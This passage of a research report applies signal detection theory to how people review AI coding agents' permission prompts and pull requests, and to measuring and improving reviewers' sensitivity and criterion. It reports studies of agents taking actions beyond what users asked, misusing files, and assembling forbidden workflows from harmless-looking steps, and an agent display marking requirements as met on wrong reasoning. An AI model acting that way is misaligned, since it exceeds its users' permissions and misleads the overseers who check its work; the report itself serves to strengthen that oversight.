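| Late, if false alarms stay the same | 5% | 3% | 0.24 | 1.76 |
| Late, if sensitivity stays the same | 5% | 0.5% | 0.93 | 2.11 |

The published hit rates fit two explanations equally well. If testers still rejected 3% of safe commands, they had lost most of their ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones. If they rejected only 0.5%, that ability hadn't changed, but they needed more evidence of danger before refusing a command.

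Lapses of attention would also fit these results. If late testers judged 30% of prompts exactly as before and approved the rest unread, they would catch 5% of dangerous commands and reject 0.9% of safe ones.

The testers' answers to the ordinary prompts could help decide between these accounts. Out of every 1,000 safe prompts late in their sessions, testers would reject about 30 if their false-alarm rate had stayed the same, 9 if their attention had lapsed and 5 if only their criterion had moved. The vendor may already have this evidence if it kept the answers.

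The borrowed 3% is only a rough substitute for the false-alarm rate. It comes from people with their own files at stake, who may reject a safe command because they have thought of a better approach. It also averages over whole sessions, so it can't show how false alarms changed. And it includes commands that users were right to refuse. If 2% of prompts deserved rejection and users caught them all, they rejected only about 1% of the rest. The early d′ would then be 1.4, and the late one 0.7 if the false-alarm rate stayed the same.

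Anthropic has published both error rates for auto mode, though on different data. In the earlier tests, auto mode let through 17% of 52 overreaching actions from real sessions and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones, which corresponds to a d′ of about 3.6. This is far better than the testers' 0.93, but some of the 52 actions were in the set because an employee had refused them, so the test is weak evidence of how auto mode compares with an attentive person. Anthropic says that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

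Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recorded both kinds of error. 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action separately let through about 40% of these overreaching actions, while completion of the required actions remained high. If they approved 95% of the required actions, for example, their d′ would be about 1.9.

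The first group missed far less than Anthropic's testers did, but more than a third of the actions were flawed and the day ended after 18 prompts. The rarity of flawed actions doesn't fully explain why people miss them, though. A second group first set rules for four kinds of action and mostly chose "ask me". They let through about 60% of the overreaching actions, nearly always by approving them when asked, even though those actions made up a larger share of their prompts. The designs differed in several ways, so the reason isn't clear, but having set rules may have made people feel protected.

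### What users say about their own approvals

Users' own reports support the suspicion that many prompts get little attention. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, questioned 16 people before testing a new permission system on them. Only 3 said that they read prompts carefully, and 13 said that they use "Always Allow" simply to stop prompts from appearing. The 13 may include people who do this only occasionally, because the possible answers were "never", "sometimes", "often" and "always". In the experiment, with a researcher watching by video, participants chose the standard "Always Allow" button in only 13% of decisions.

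A larger survey gives a more favorable picture of how carefully people review requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their diligence, so the true shares who approve by default and who have become less careful are probably higher.

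Some interviewees blamed haste. One said they often approve requests with little scrutiny when hurrying to finish work. Another, with three hours to deliver, described having the assistant generate the code, then testing and shipping it without reading any of it. These accounts show that hurried approval happens, but two interviews are too few to show how common it is. The second person did still review the code in part by testing it, which can reveal flaws that reading misses.

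Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than preference. If a programmer approves 40 deletions while rushing to meet a deadline, a permission system that learns from past answers may stop requiring approval for deletions.

Worrying about the risks doesn't seem to make people more careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that 68% of surveyed developers were very or extremely concerned about agents leaking secrets. Those who knew of a security or privacy incident had 2.8 times the odds of approving actions without close review (plausible range 1.3 to 5.8), even after adjustment for how much and how long they had used agents. Knowing about incidents probably doesn't cause carelessness, but it clearly isn't enough to prevent it. Someone can believe that agents are dangerous in general and still expect the next prompt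 to be harmless.

Reading carefully also has limits, because a prompt may not show what an action will do. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had let actions run automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some cases involved both). For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

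In the diffusion model, a prompt like this has a drift rate near zero, so spending longer on it hardly improves the decision. We can't estimate from the reports how often people miss such commands, because nobody files a report when an approval turns out well. The reports do show that a missed flaw isn't always a sign of haste. The misses by Anthropic's testers are harder to excuse, because the planted command was clearly dangerous.

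### Code review after output doubled

Programmers usually submit finished work as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI.

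The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Human review became thinner:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

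Reviewers do not seem to have put in less effort, even though the share of reviews with comments fell. The total number of pull requests with a commented review rose by about two-thirds. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals doubled. This would fit reviewers having a fixed amount of attention and approving the rest without comment.

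An approval without comment doesn't prove that the review was careless, because a person can read a good change carefully and have nothing to add. The AI reviewer may also have already raised the points that a human would have made.

Even so, the share of pull requests that the company merged into its code fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change (reverts) stayed about the same. He and colleagues warn that the merge rate "says little about quality" once review has become more lenient or automated. They put more weight on the stable revert rate, which they interpret as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

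But the revert rate is a crude measure of how closely reviewers check changes. Suppose 3% of changes are flawed, a third of the flaws that get through lead to a revert, and developers undo another 2% of changes for unrelated reasons. If reviewers went from catching 80% of flaws to 40%, three times as many flaws would reach users, but the revert rate would rise only from 2.2% to 2.6%.

A flat revert rate could also mean that automated review caught the flaws people no longer looked for, or that better AI tools produced fewer flaws. Judging by their comments, human reviewers examined a smaller share of the code. The records don't show how many flaws the reviewers missed or how many sound changes they rejected, so nobody can calculate d′ or c from them.

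### Quick decisions and easy items

If hurried reviewers approve by default, most quick decisions in a log should be approvals. But the same pattern would appear even if haste had no effect, because sound, simple items are quick to approve.

Suppose a programmer reviews 1,000 prompts with no time limit and never makes a mistake. Of these, 900 are routine, take two seconds each and are flawed 1% of the time. The other 100 are complicated, take 30 seconds each and are flawed 20% of the time. The programmer therefore approves 99% of the prompts they answer quickly and 80% of those they answer slowly. Spending 30 seconds on each routine prompt wouldn't change any of their answers.

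Approvals can also look faster than rejections because the software asks for a reason when a reviewer rejects, and the recorded time includes the typing. And a reviewer who starts nearer to "approve" reaches that boundary sooner even without a deadline. Comparing quick reviewers with slow ones doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure, because fast people aren't necessarily hurried.

Studies of public code show why fast approvals are hard to interpret. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no outside review or comment, and that these requests closed faster than others. Carelessness could explain this, but *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), which also found that agents' pull requests merged faster, suggests that they may be more limited in scope and so quicker to assess. Pull requests from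 four of the five agents in that study also drew more comments than people's did, which is evidence against a general lack of attention.

Review rates also depend on who submits the work. In data from 224 organisations, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. One likely reason is that some prolific contributors use AI heavily and get little review whatever tools they use.

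Recorded response times can wrongly suggest that slower reviewers approve more. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines, but the time before they responded grew to 3.5 times as long. The study's explanation is that pull requests spent longer waiting in a queue while reviewers spent less time inspecting them.

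That explanation is plausible, especially as approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same period. The pull requests didn't get smaller either, although size is a poor guide to how many flaws they contained. Reviewers may also have learned which agents to trust. Without a record of when someone opened the code and how long they looked at it, we can't tell how much of the elapsed time they spent reading.

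A log could show whether quick decisions came from haste or from easy items only if something had cut reviewers' time without changing what they reviewed. The closest case is the company in He and colleagues' study, where reviewers' workload doubled, but the pull requests became larger at the same time, and AI wrote most of them.

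## How can a reviewer's sensitivity and criterion be measured and improved?

Ordinary approval records rarely show which items were flawed, so a team has to mix items of known quality into a reviewer's normal work to measure the reviewer's sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c).

### Planting items of known quality

To test the programmer, a team needs some changes that a colleague has deliberately broken and others that colleagues have checked thoroughly. The software adds both kinds to the queue and discards each broken change after the programmer answers, so a wrong approval does no harm. It records each answer and the time between opening the change and choosing, which excludes time spent waiting in the queue or typing a reason.

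A fingerprint experiment shows why the test needs both kinds. In *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching*, Robson, Searston and colleagues (2024) tested 44 examiners and 44 untrained people on pairs of prints that were very hard to tell apart. They counted a correct "same finger" answer as a hit. The table converts their results so that prints from different fingers are the flawed items instead, and gives d′ and c, calculated from each group's combined answers.

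| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners | 88% | 23% | 1.9 | −0.2 |
| Untrained people | 48% | 30% | 0.5 | 0.3 |

On matching prints alone, the examiners look only slightly better, with 77% correct against 70%. Nearly all of their advantage comes from spotting prints that don't match.

The planted flaws should be about as hard to find as the flaws the assistant really makes. If they are too easy, every reviewer will look skilled. When a team tests reviewers before and after a training course, an easier second test can look like improvement. When Robson and colleagues simulated a course that taught nothing, with three easy items among the 24 in the second test, more than half of the simulated experiments showed a statistically significant improvement. Giving half the reviewers the two tests in the opposite order guards against this.

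Reviewers' scores are hard to compare if they can answer "not sure". Robson and colleagues cite a handwriting study in which professional examiners got 73% of cases right, got 4% wrong and called 23% inconclusive. Novices got 80% right and 12% wrong. Either group can look better, depending on how researchers count the inconclusive answers. Leaving them out raises cautious people's scores because it removes the hardest cases, while scoring them as coin tosses puts cautious people at a disadvantage. Robson and colleagues suggest asking everyone for a definite answer and asking separately whether the evidence is sufficient.

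### From counts to d′ and c

If the programmer rejects 10 of 50 planted flaws and none of 50 sound changes, the false-alarm rate is 0, which has no usable z value. The log-linear correction solves this by adding 0.5 to the hits and to the false alarms, and 1 to the number of items of each kind. In *Evaluation of a Frequency-Lowering Algorithm for Adults With High-Frequency Hearing Loss*, for instance, 24 hits out of 24 become 24.5 out of 25.

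The programmer's hit rate becomes 10.5/51, or 20.6%, and the false-alarm rate becomes 0.5/51, or 1.0%, which gives a d′ of 1.5 and a c of 1.6. If the programmer had rejected none of 500 sound changes, the corrected false-alarm rate would be 0.1% and d′ would be 2.3. The observed rates are the same in both tests, so the difference in d′ comes only from the correction. Using sound changes that look slightly suspicious, like the lures in the vigilance experiment, would help here.

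A statistical model fitted to all the reviewers can avoid the correction. In *Disentangling the Relationship between Physician and Organizational Performance*, doctors decided whether to make an urgent referral in 24 cases that called for one and 24 that didn't. Some doctors had no hits or no false alarms, so the researchers added 0.5 to every cell for every doctor before calculating d′ and c. They also fitted a regression that didn't need this correction.

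The simplest regression of this kind is

z(chance of rejecting) = −k + d′ × flaw

where flaw is 1 for a flawed item and 0 for a sound one, and k is again the distance from the centre of the sound curve to the cut-off. A team can add a term for whether the reviewer had a deadline and another for the combination of a deadline and a flaw. The first estimates how far the deadline moves the cut-off, and the second how much it changes d′.

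Small samples are a bigger problem than zeros. A reviewer who catches 10 of 50 planted flaws has a hit rate of 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 33%. Even if the false-alarm rate is exactly 3%, d′ could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.4. With 40 catches in 200, the interval for the hit rate is still 15% to 26%.

Comparing two speeds takes even more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the hit rate from 60% to 50%, a team needs about 390 planted flaws at each speed. Reviewing that many would take up too much of one programmer's working time, so the team would have to combine results from several reviewers. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, so 390 answers from four people provide less information than 390 from a hundred people.

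### Confidence ratings trace the whole curve

Confidence ratings give several points on the reviewer's ROC from one test. Suppose the programmer rates 100 flawed and 100 sound changes on a four-point scale:

| Rating | Flawed | Sound | Hits if the cut-off is here | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure to reject | 31 | 2 | 31% | 2% | 1.6 |
| Probably reject | 29 | 9 | 60% | 11% | 1.5 |
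| Probably approve | 29 | 29 | 89% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Sure to approve | 11 | 60 | 100% | 100% | – |

Each row treats its own rating and everything above it as a rejection. The reviewer appears very lenient if only the top rating counts as a rejection and strict if the top three do, but d′ stays at about 1.5. This suggests that the two curves have similar widths. If d′ rose or fell steadily down the table, the team should instead report the area under the ROC, which is 1 for perfect performance, 0.5 for guessing and 0.83 here.

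Repeating the test under a deadline would show whether haste moves the programmer along this curve or onto a lower one.

A reasonable approach is to ask the programmer for a rating after a random sample of planted and ordinary changes. Asking after every change would slow them down and might make them more careful, while asking only after planted changes would reveal which changes were planted.

### Planted flaws can shift the criterion

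If 30 of the programmer's 1,000 weekly changes are flawed, planting 50 more flawed changes raises the share that are flawed from 3% to 7.6%. People become less lenient as flaws become more common, so planting flaws to measure the reviewer's criterion may also change it.

The formula for the best criterion shows how large the effect could be. For a reviewer with d′ = 2 who treats both errors as equally bad, the best c falls from 1.74 to 1.25. If the reviewer adapts fully, the hit rate rises from 23% to 40%, and the test greatly overstates how safe the unobserved weeks are. Spreading the 50 flaws over 5,000 changes raises prevalence only to 4% and the hit rate to 28%. Evans and colleagues spread out their planted mammograms in this way.

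Telling reviewers that some flaws are planted could lead them to look for flaws more than they normally would. A team that wants to know how people normally review should plant few flaws and report the results later. A team that mainly wants reviewers to catch more flaws might plant more of them and report the results sooner.

### Clearer evidence

In the diffusion model, better evidence raises the drift rate, so it should make decisions faster and more accurate. Experiments with clearer displays have only partly confirmed this.

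Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested requests that look harmless on their own. In their example, a user tells an AI agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and several steps later asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the problem is visible only in the file's history.

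Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays. This gave 960 decisions, 240 for each display. Hossain and colleagues did not report d′ or c, so the values below are calculated from their published counts, pooled.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | d′ | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16.3 s |
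| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's restrictions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33.2 s |

From the barest display to the fullest, misses fell by more than half while false alarms rose from 8.3% to 14.2%. People seem to have become both better at spotting unsafe requests and readier to reject, though the evidence for the second change is stronger. Even if we treat all the decisions as independent, which overstates the precision, the 95% interval for the rise in d′ includes zero (about −0.02 to 1.06), while the interval for the fall in c is 0.30 to 0.84.

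About 0.26 of the 0.57 fall in c follows from the rise in d′, because c = k − d′/2. The rest is a fall in k, meaning that people rejected more of the safe requests too. Seeing the user's restrictions may have reminded them what could go wrong. Pooling answers from reviewers with different criteria can also lower the measured d′. If two reviewers both have d′ = 2 but one has c = −1 and the other c = 1, their combined answers give a d′ of 1.3.

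The two fullest displays contained the same facts, but the better organised one added a sentence stating what the action would do, such as sending the auditor a file built from raw invoice rows. People who saw it approved fewer unsafe requests than people who saw the log, by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points (95% interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more). Most of the measured improvement therefore came from supplying the facts, and the benefit of organising them remains uncertain. When the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each display.

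Better displays also lead to more false alarms and longer reviews. If 3% of requests were flawed, the same error rates would mean that, for every 1,000 requests, reviewers caught about 9 more flaws, raised 57 more false alarms and, at the median times, spent nearly five more hours reviewing. Hossain and colleagues warn that reviewers who rarely meet violations may behave differently from their volunteers. They did not preregister their analysis, and describe it as exploratory.

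Some displays mainly help people accept good advice. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) asked 131 students to accept or reject a computer's choice of uninhabited vehicle. The computer was right 75% of the time. When a fuller display showed how it had scored each vehicle, correct decisions took 10.7 seconds on average instead of 11.7, and d′ rose from 1.81 to 2.15.

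All of this gain came from cases where the advice was sound. False alarms, in which people rejected sound advice, fell from about 14% to 9%, but people still accepted 27% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 28% before. In this report's convention, c rose from 0.25 to 0.39. A rise in d′ would by itself lower c, so people had become clearly more willing to agree. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people may not always examine the extra information closely enough to check the advice.

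Gegoff and colleagues found much the same in a similar task. Showing how the computer had calculated its scores cut the time for correct decisions from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds but did not improve the rejection of wrong advice. The experiment used two computers, one more reliable than the other. Even when shown the calculations, people rejected only 65% of the more reliable computer's bad recommendations, compared with 76% of the less reliable computer's.

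A display that helps people decide faster can also make them more confident in their mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 employees of a technology company to judge whether an AI agent's answers to research questions were correct. The standard display listed everything the agent had done. The new display also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each.

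With the new display, people took 230 seconds instead of 271 to correctly identify a wrong answer, but overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%. When they mistook a wrong answer for a correct one, their average confidence rose from 3.64 to 4.82 out of 7. The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that accuracy rose because they rejected none of the correct answers with the new display, instead of two.

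The new display put green ticks on requirements that were met according to the agent's own reasoning, so the reviewer also saw a tick when that reasoning was wrong. In the diffusion model, a false tick on a flawed item is evidence for approving it, so the accumulated evidence can move faster toward the wrong decision. With only 12 participants, the size of the effect on confidence is very uncertain, but the effect is still a good reason to measure misses separately from speed and overall accuracy.

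### More time, or fewer items

Giving reviewers more time should let them widen their decision boundaries and make fewer errors, provided the screen contains some sign of the flaw. Without one, the drift rate is zero, and increasing the distance between the boundaries from 2 to 4 raises the average decision time from 1 second to 4 seconds while the reviewer is still guessing.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes something similar in people overseeing AI agents. The 36 participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but when they missed a hidden defect, it was because they hadn't produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed it or, sometimes, because they had misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding the defect varied a lot. An unhurried programmer could run ten tests and still approve a flawed refund calculation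 because none of the tests used an order with an odd number of cents.

A forced delay, such as an "approve" button that stays grey for ten seconds, helps only if the reviewer uses the time to gather evidence. Someone who decided after two seconds can spend the other eight waiting for the button. In the diffusion model, the accumulated evidence has already reached a boundary, and waiting doesn't move it back. This may be why forced delays have had mixed results in visual search.

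Extra time doesn't help much either if reviewers spend it on the wrong work. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people shown the log took about five seconds longer than people shown the organised display and, if anything, approved more unsafe requests. They probably spent some of that time working out how the earlier steps fitted together. A delay might do more good if the software prompted the reviewer to open the relevant file or run a test that would fail if the change were wrong.

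Reviewing fewer items can leave more time for each without lengthening the day. Suppose a programmer has an hour to review 120 requests, three of them flawed, which leaves 30 seconds for each. If reliable rules could approve 80 harmless requests automatically, the programmer would have 90 seconds for each of the other 40. The prevalence of flaws among those 40 would also triple, from 2.5% to 7.5%, which should make the programmer less lenient. The rules have to be accurate because nobody will review the flawed requests they approve.

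### Judging before seeing the AI's verdict

If a programmer reads a change and records a decision before seeing an AI reviewer's verdict, the verdict can't shift the programmer's starting point toward "approve". Another approach is to help people explore the evidence without showing them a recommendation. In Benk and Miller's experiment, this left the criterion unchanged.

But people then tend to stick with their own first answer. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting faked videos. When the AI disagreed with a person's first answer, people adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own 80% of the time if the AI was wrong.

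If we treat each piece of conflicting advice as an item under review, these people rejected 80% of the flawed items and 66% of the sound ones. That gives a d′ of 0.4 and a c of −0.6, which indicates a bias toward rejection. Judging first may therefore replace people's bias toward the AI's advice with a bias toward their own judgment.

Berger and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by never showing the AI's answer to the person. One person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. When each judge is right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the chance of a correct final answer is

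(0.8 × 0.8) + (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.90

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other terms cover cases where only one of them is right and the second person sides with whichever is right. The second person has to judge 32% of cases.

In practice, human and AI errors are related, because a case that misleads an AI often misleads people too. When Berger and colleagues combined the recorded judgments in this way, the procedure was still more accurate in all ten datasets than giving people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). A second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

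Much of the gain came from agreeing with the AI more often. Based on the published averages, when the AI disagreed with the first person, the AI and the tie-breaker were each right about 62% of the time, so always following the AI would have been equally accurate on average. People who saw the AI's advice and made their own final decision were right in about 52% of disagreements.

The extra agreement also leads to more misses. Compared with giving people advice, the procedure was right 10.4 percentage points more often when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less often when the AI was wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time, so per 1,000 cases there were about 80 fewer false alarms but 27 more misses. If accepting a wrong answer is more than about three times as harmful as rejecting a correct one, giving people the advice would have been better.

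The procedure also depends on people being able to do the task. In one dataset, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right only 51% of the time, and some forms of AI advice with explanations worked better than a human tie-breaker. In code review, the AI reviewer also needs to be reasonably balanced between approving and rejecting. The worst one Chen and colleagues tested rejected 96% of sound changes, so a second programmer would have to review nearly every sound change the first one approved.

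### Costs, feedback and prevalence

If reviewers can tell flawed items from sound ones but approve too readily, the team should first decide how lenient they ought to be, then try to move the criterion. If 3% of changes are flawed and a miss does 30 times as much harm as a false alarm, the best c is close to 0. The table compares four reviewers, counting each false alarm as one unit of loss.

| Reviewer | Misses per 1,000 changes | False alarms | Total loss |
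|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 2, c = 1 | 15 | 22 | 472 |
| d′ = 2, best c | 5 | 145 | 296 |
| d′ = 3, c = 1 | 9 | 6 | 284 |
| d′ = 3, best c | 2 | 62 | 125 |

For the reviewer in the top row, correcting the criterion helps almost as much as raising d′ by one unit, and it may take much less effort. However, the reviewer would also reject over six times as many sound changes, and the people who wrote them may resent that.

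Telling reviewers how likely each item is to be flawed can move their criterion. Half of the students in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment also saw whether the computer was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and learned that these meant 90% and 60%. Their d′ did not differ reliably between the two labels, but their c was 0.53 for "highly" and 0.23 for "somewhat".

If both errors are equally bad, the best criterion values would have been about 1.2 and 0.2. The students were therefore close to the best criterion when the computer was unsure, and more cautious than necessary when it was confident. The estimate for confident recommendations is rough, because each student saw only ten wrong recommendations labelled "highly confident". Showing the labels made no overall difference to accuracy.

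Telling reviewers the consequences of each kind of error is even easier, but people adapt poorly to payoffs. Changing the consequences that reviewers themselves face may work better. For example, the team could let the reviewer reject with one key and have the assistant ask later what was wrong.

The effect of feedback probably depends on which errors it reveals. Telling the programmer whether each change was sound would mostly confirm that it was, and in visual search this kind of feedback made people more inclined to say that a rare target was absent. Showing the programmer each planted flaw they missed should make them more inclined to reject changes. If they start rejecting too many sound changes, their decisions on the planted sound ones will show it.

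Judging by the visual search experiments, the best-supported way to make people less lenient is a short burst of practice in which flaws are common and feedback is immediate. Before starting on the real queue, a programmer could review ten planted changes, five of them flawed, and see the answers straight away. Nobody seems to have tested how long the effect would last in code review.
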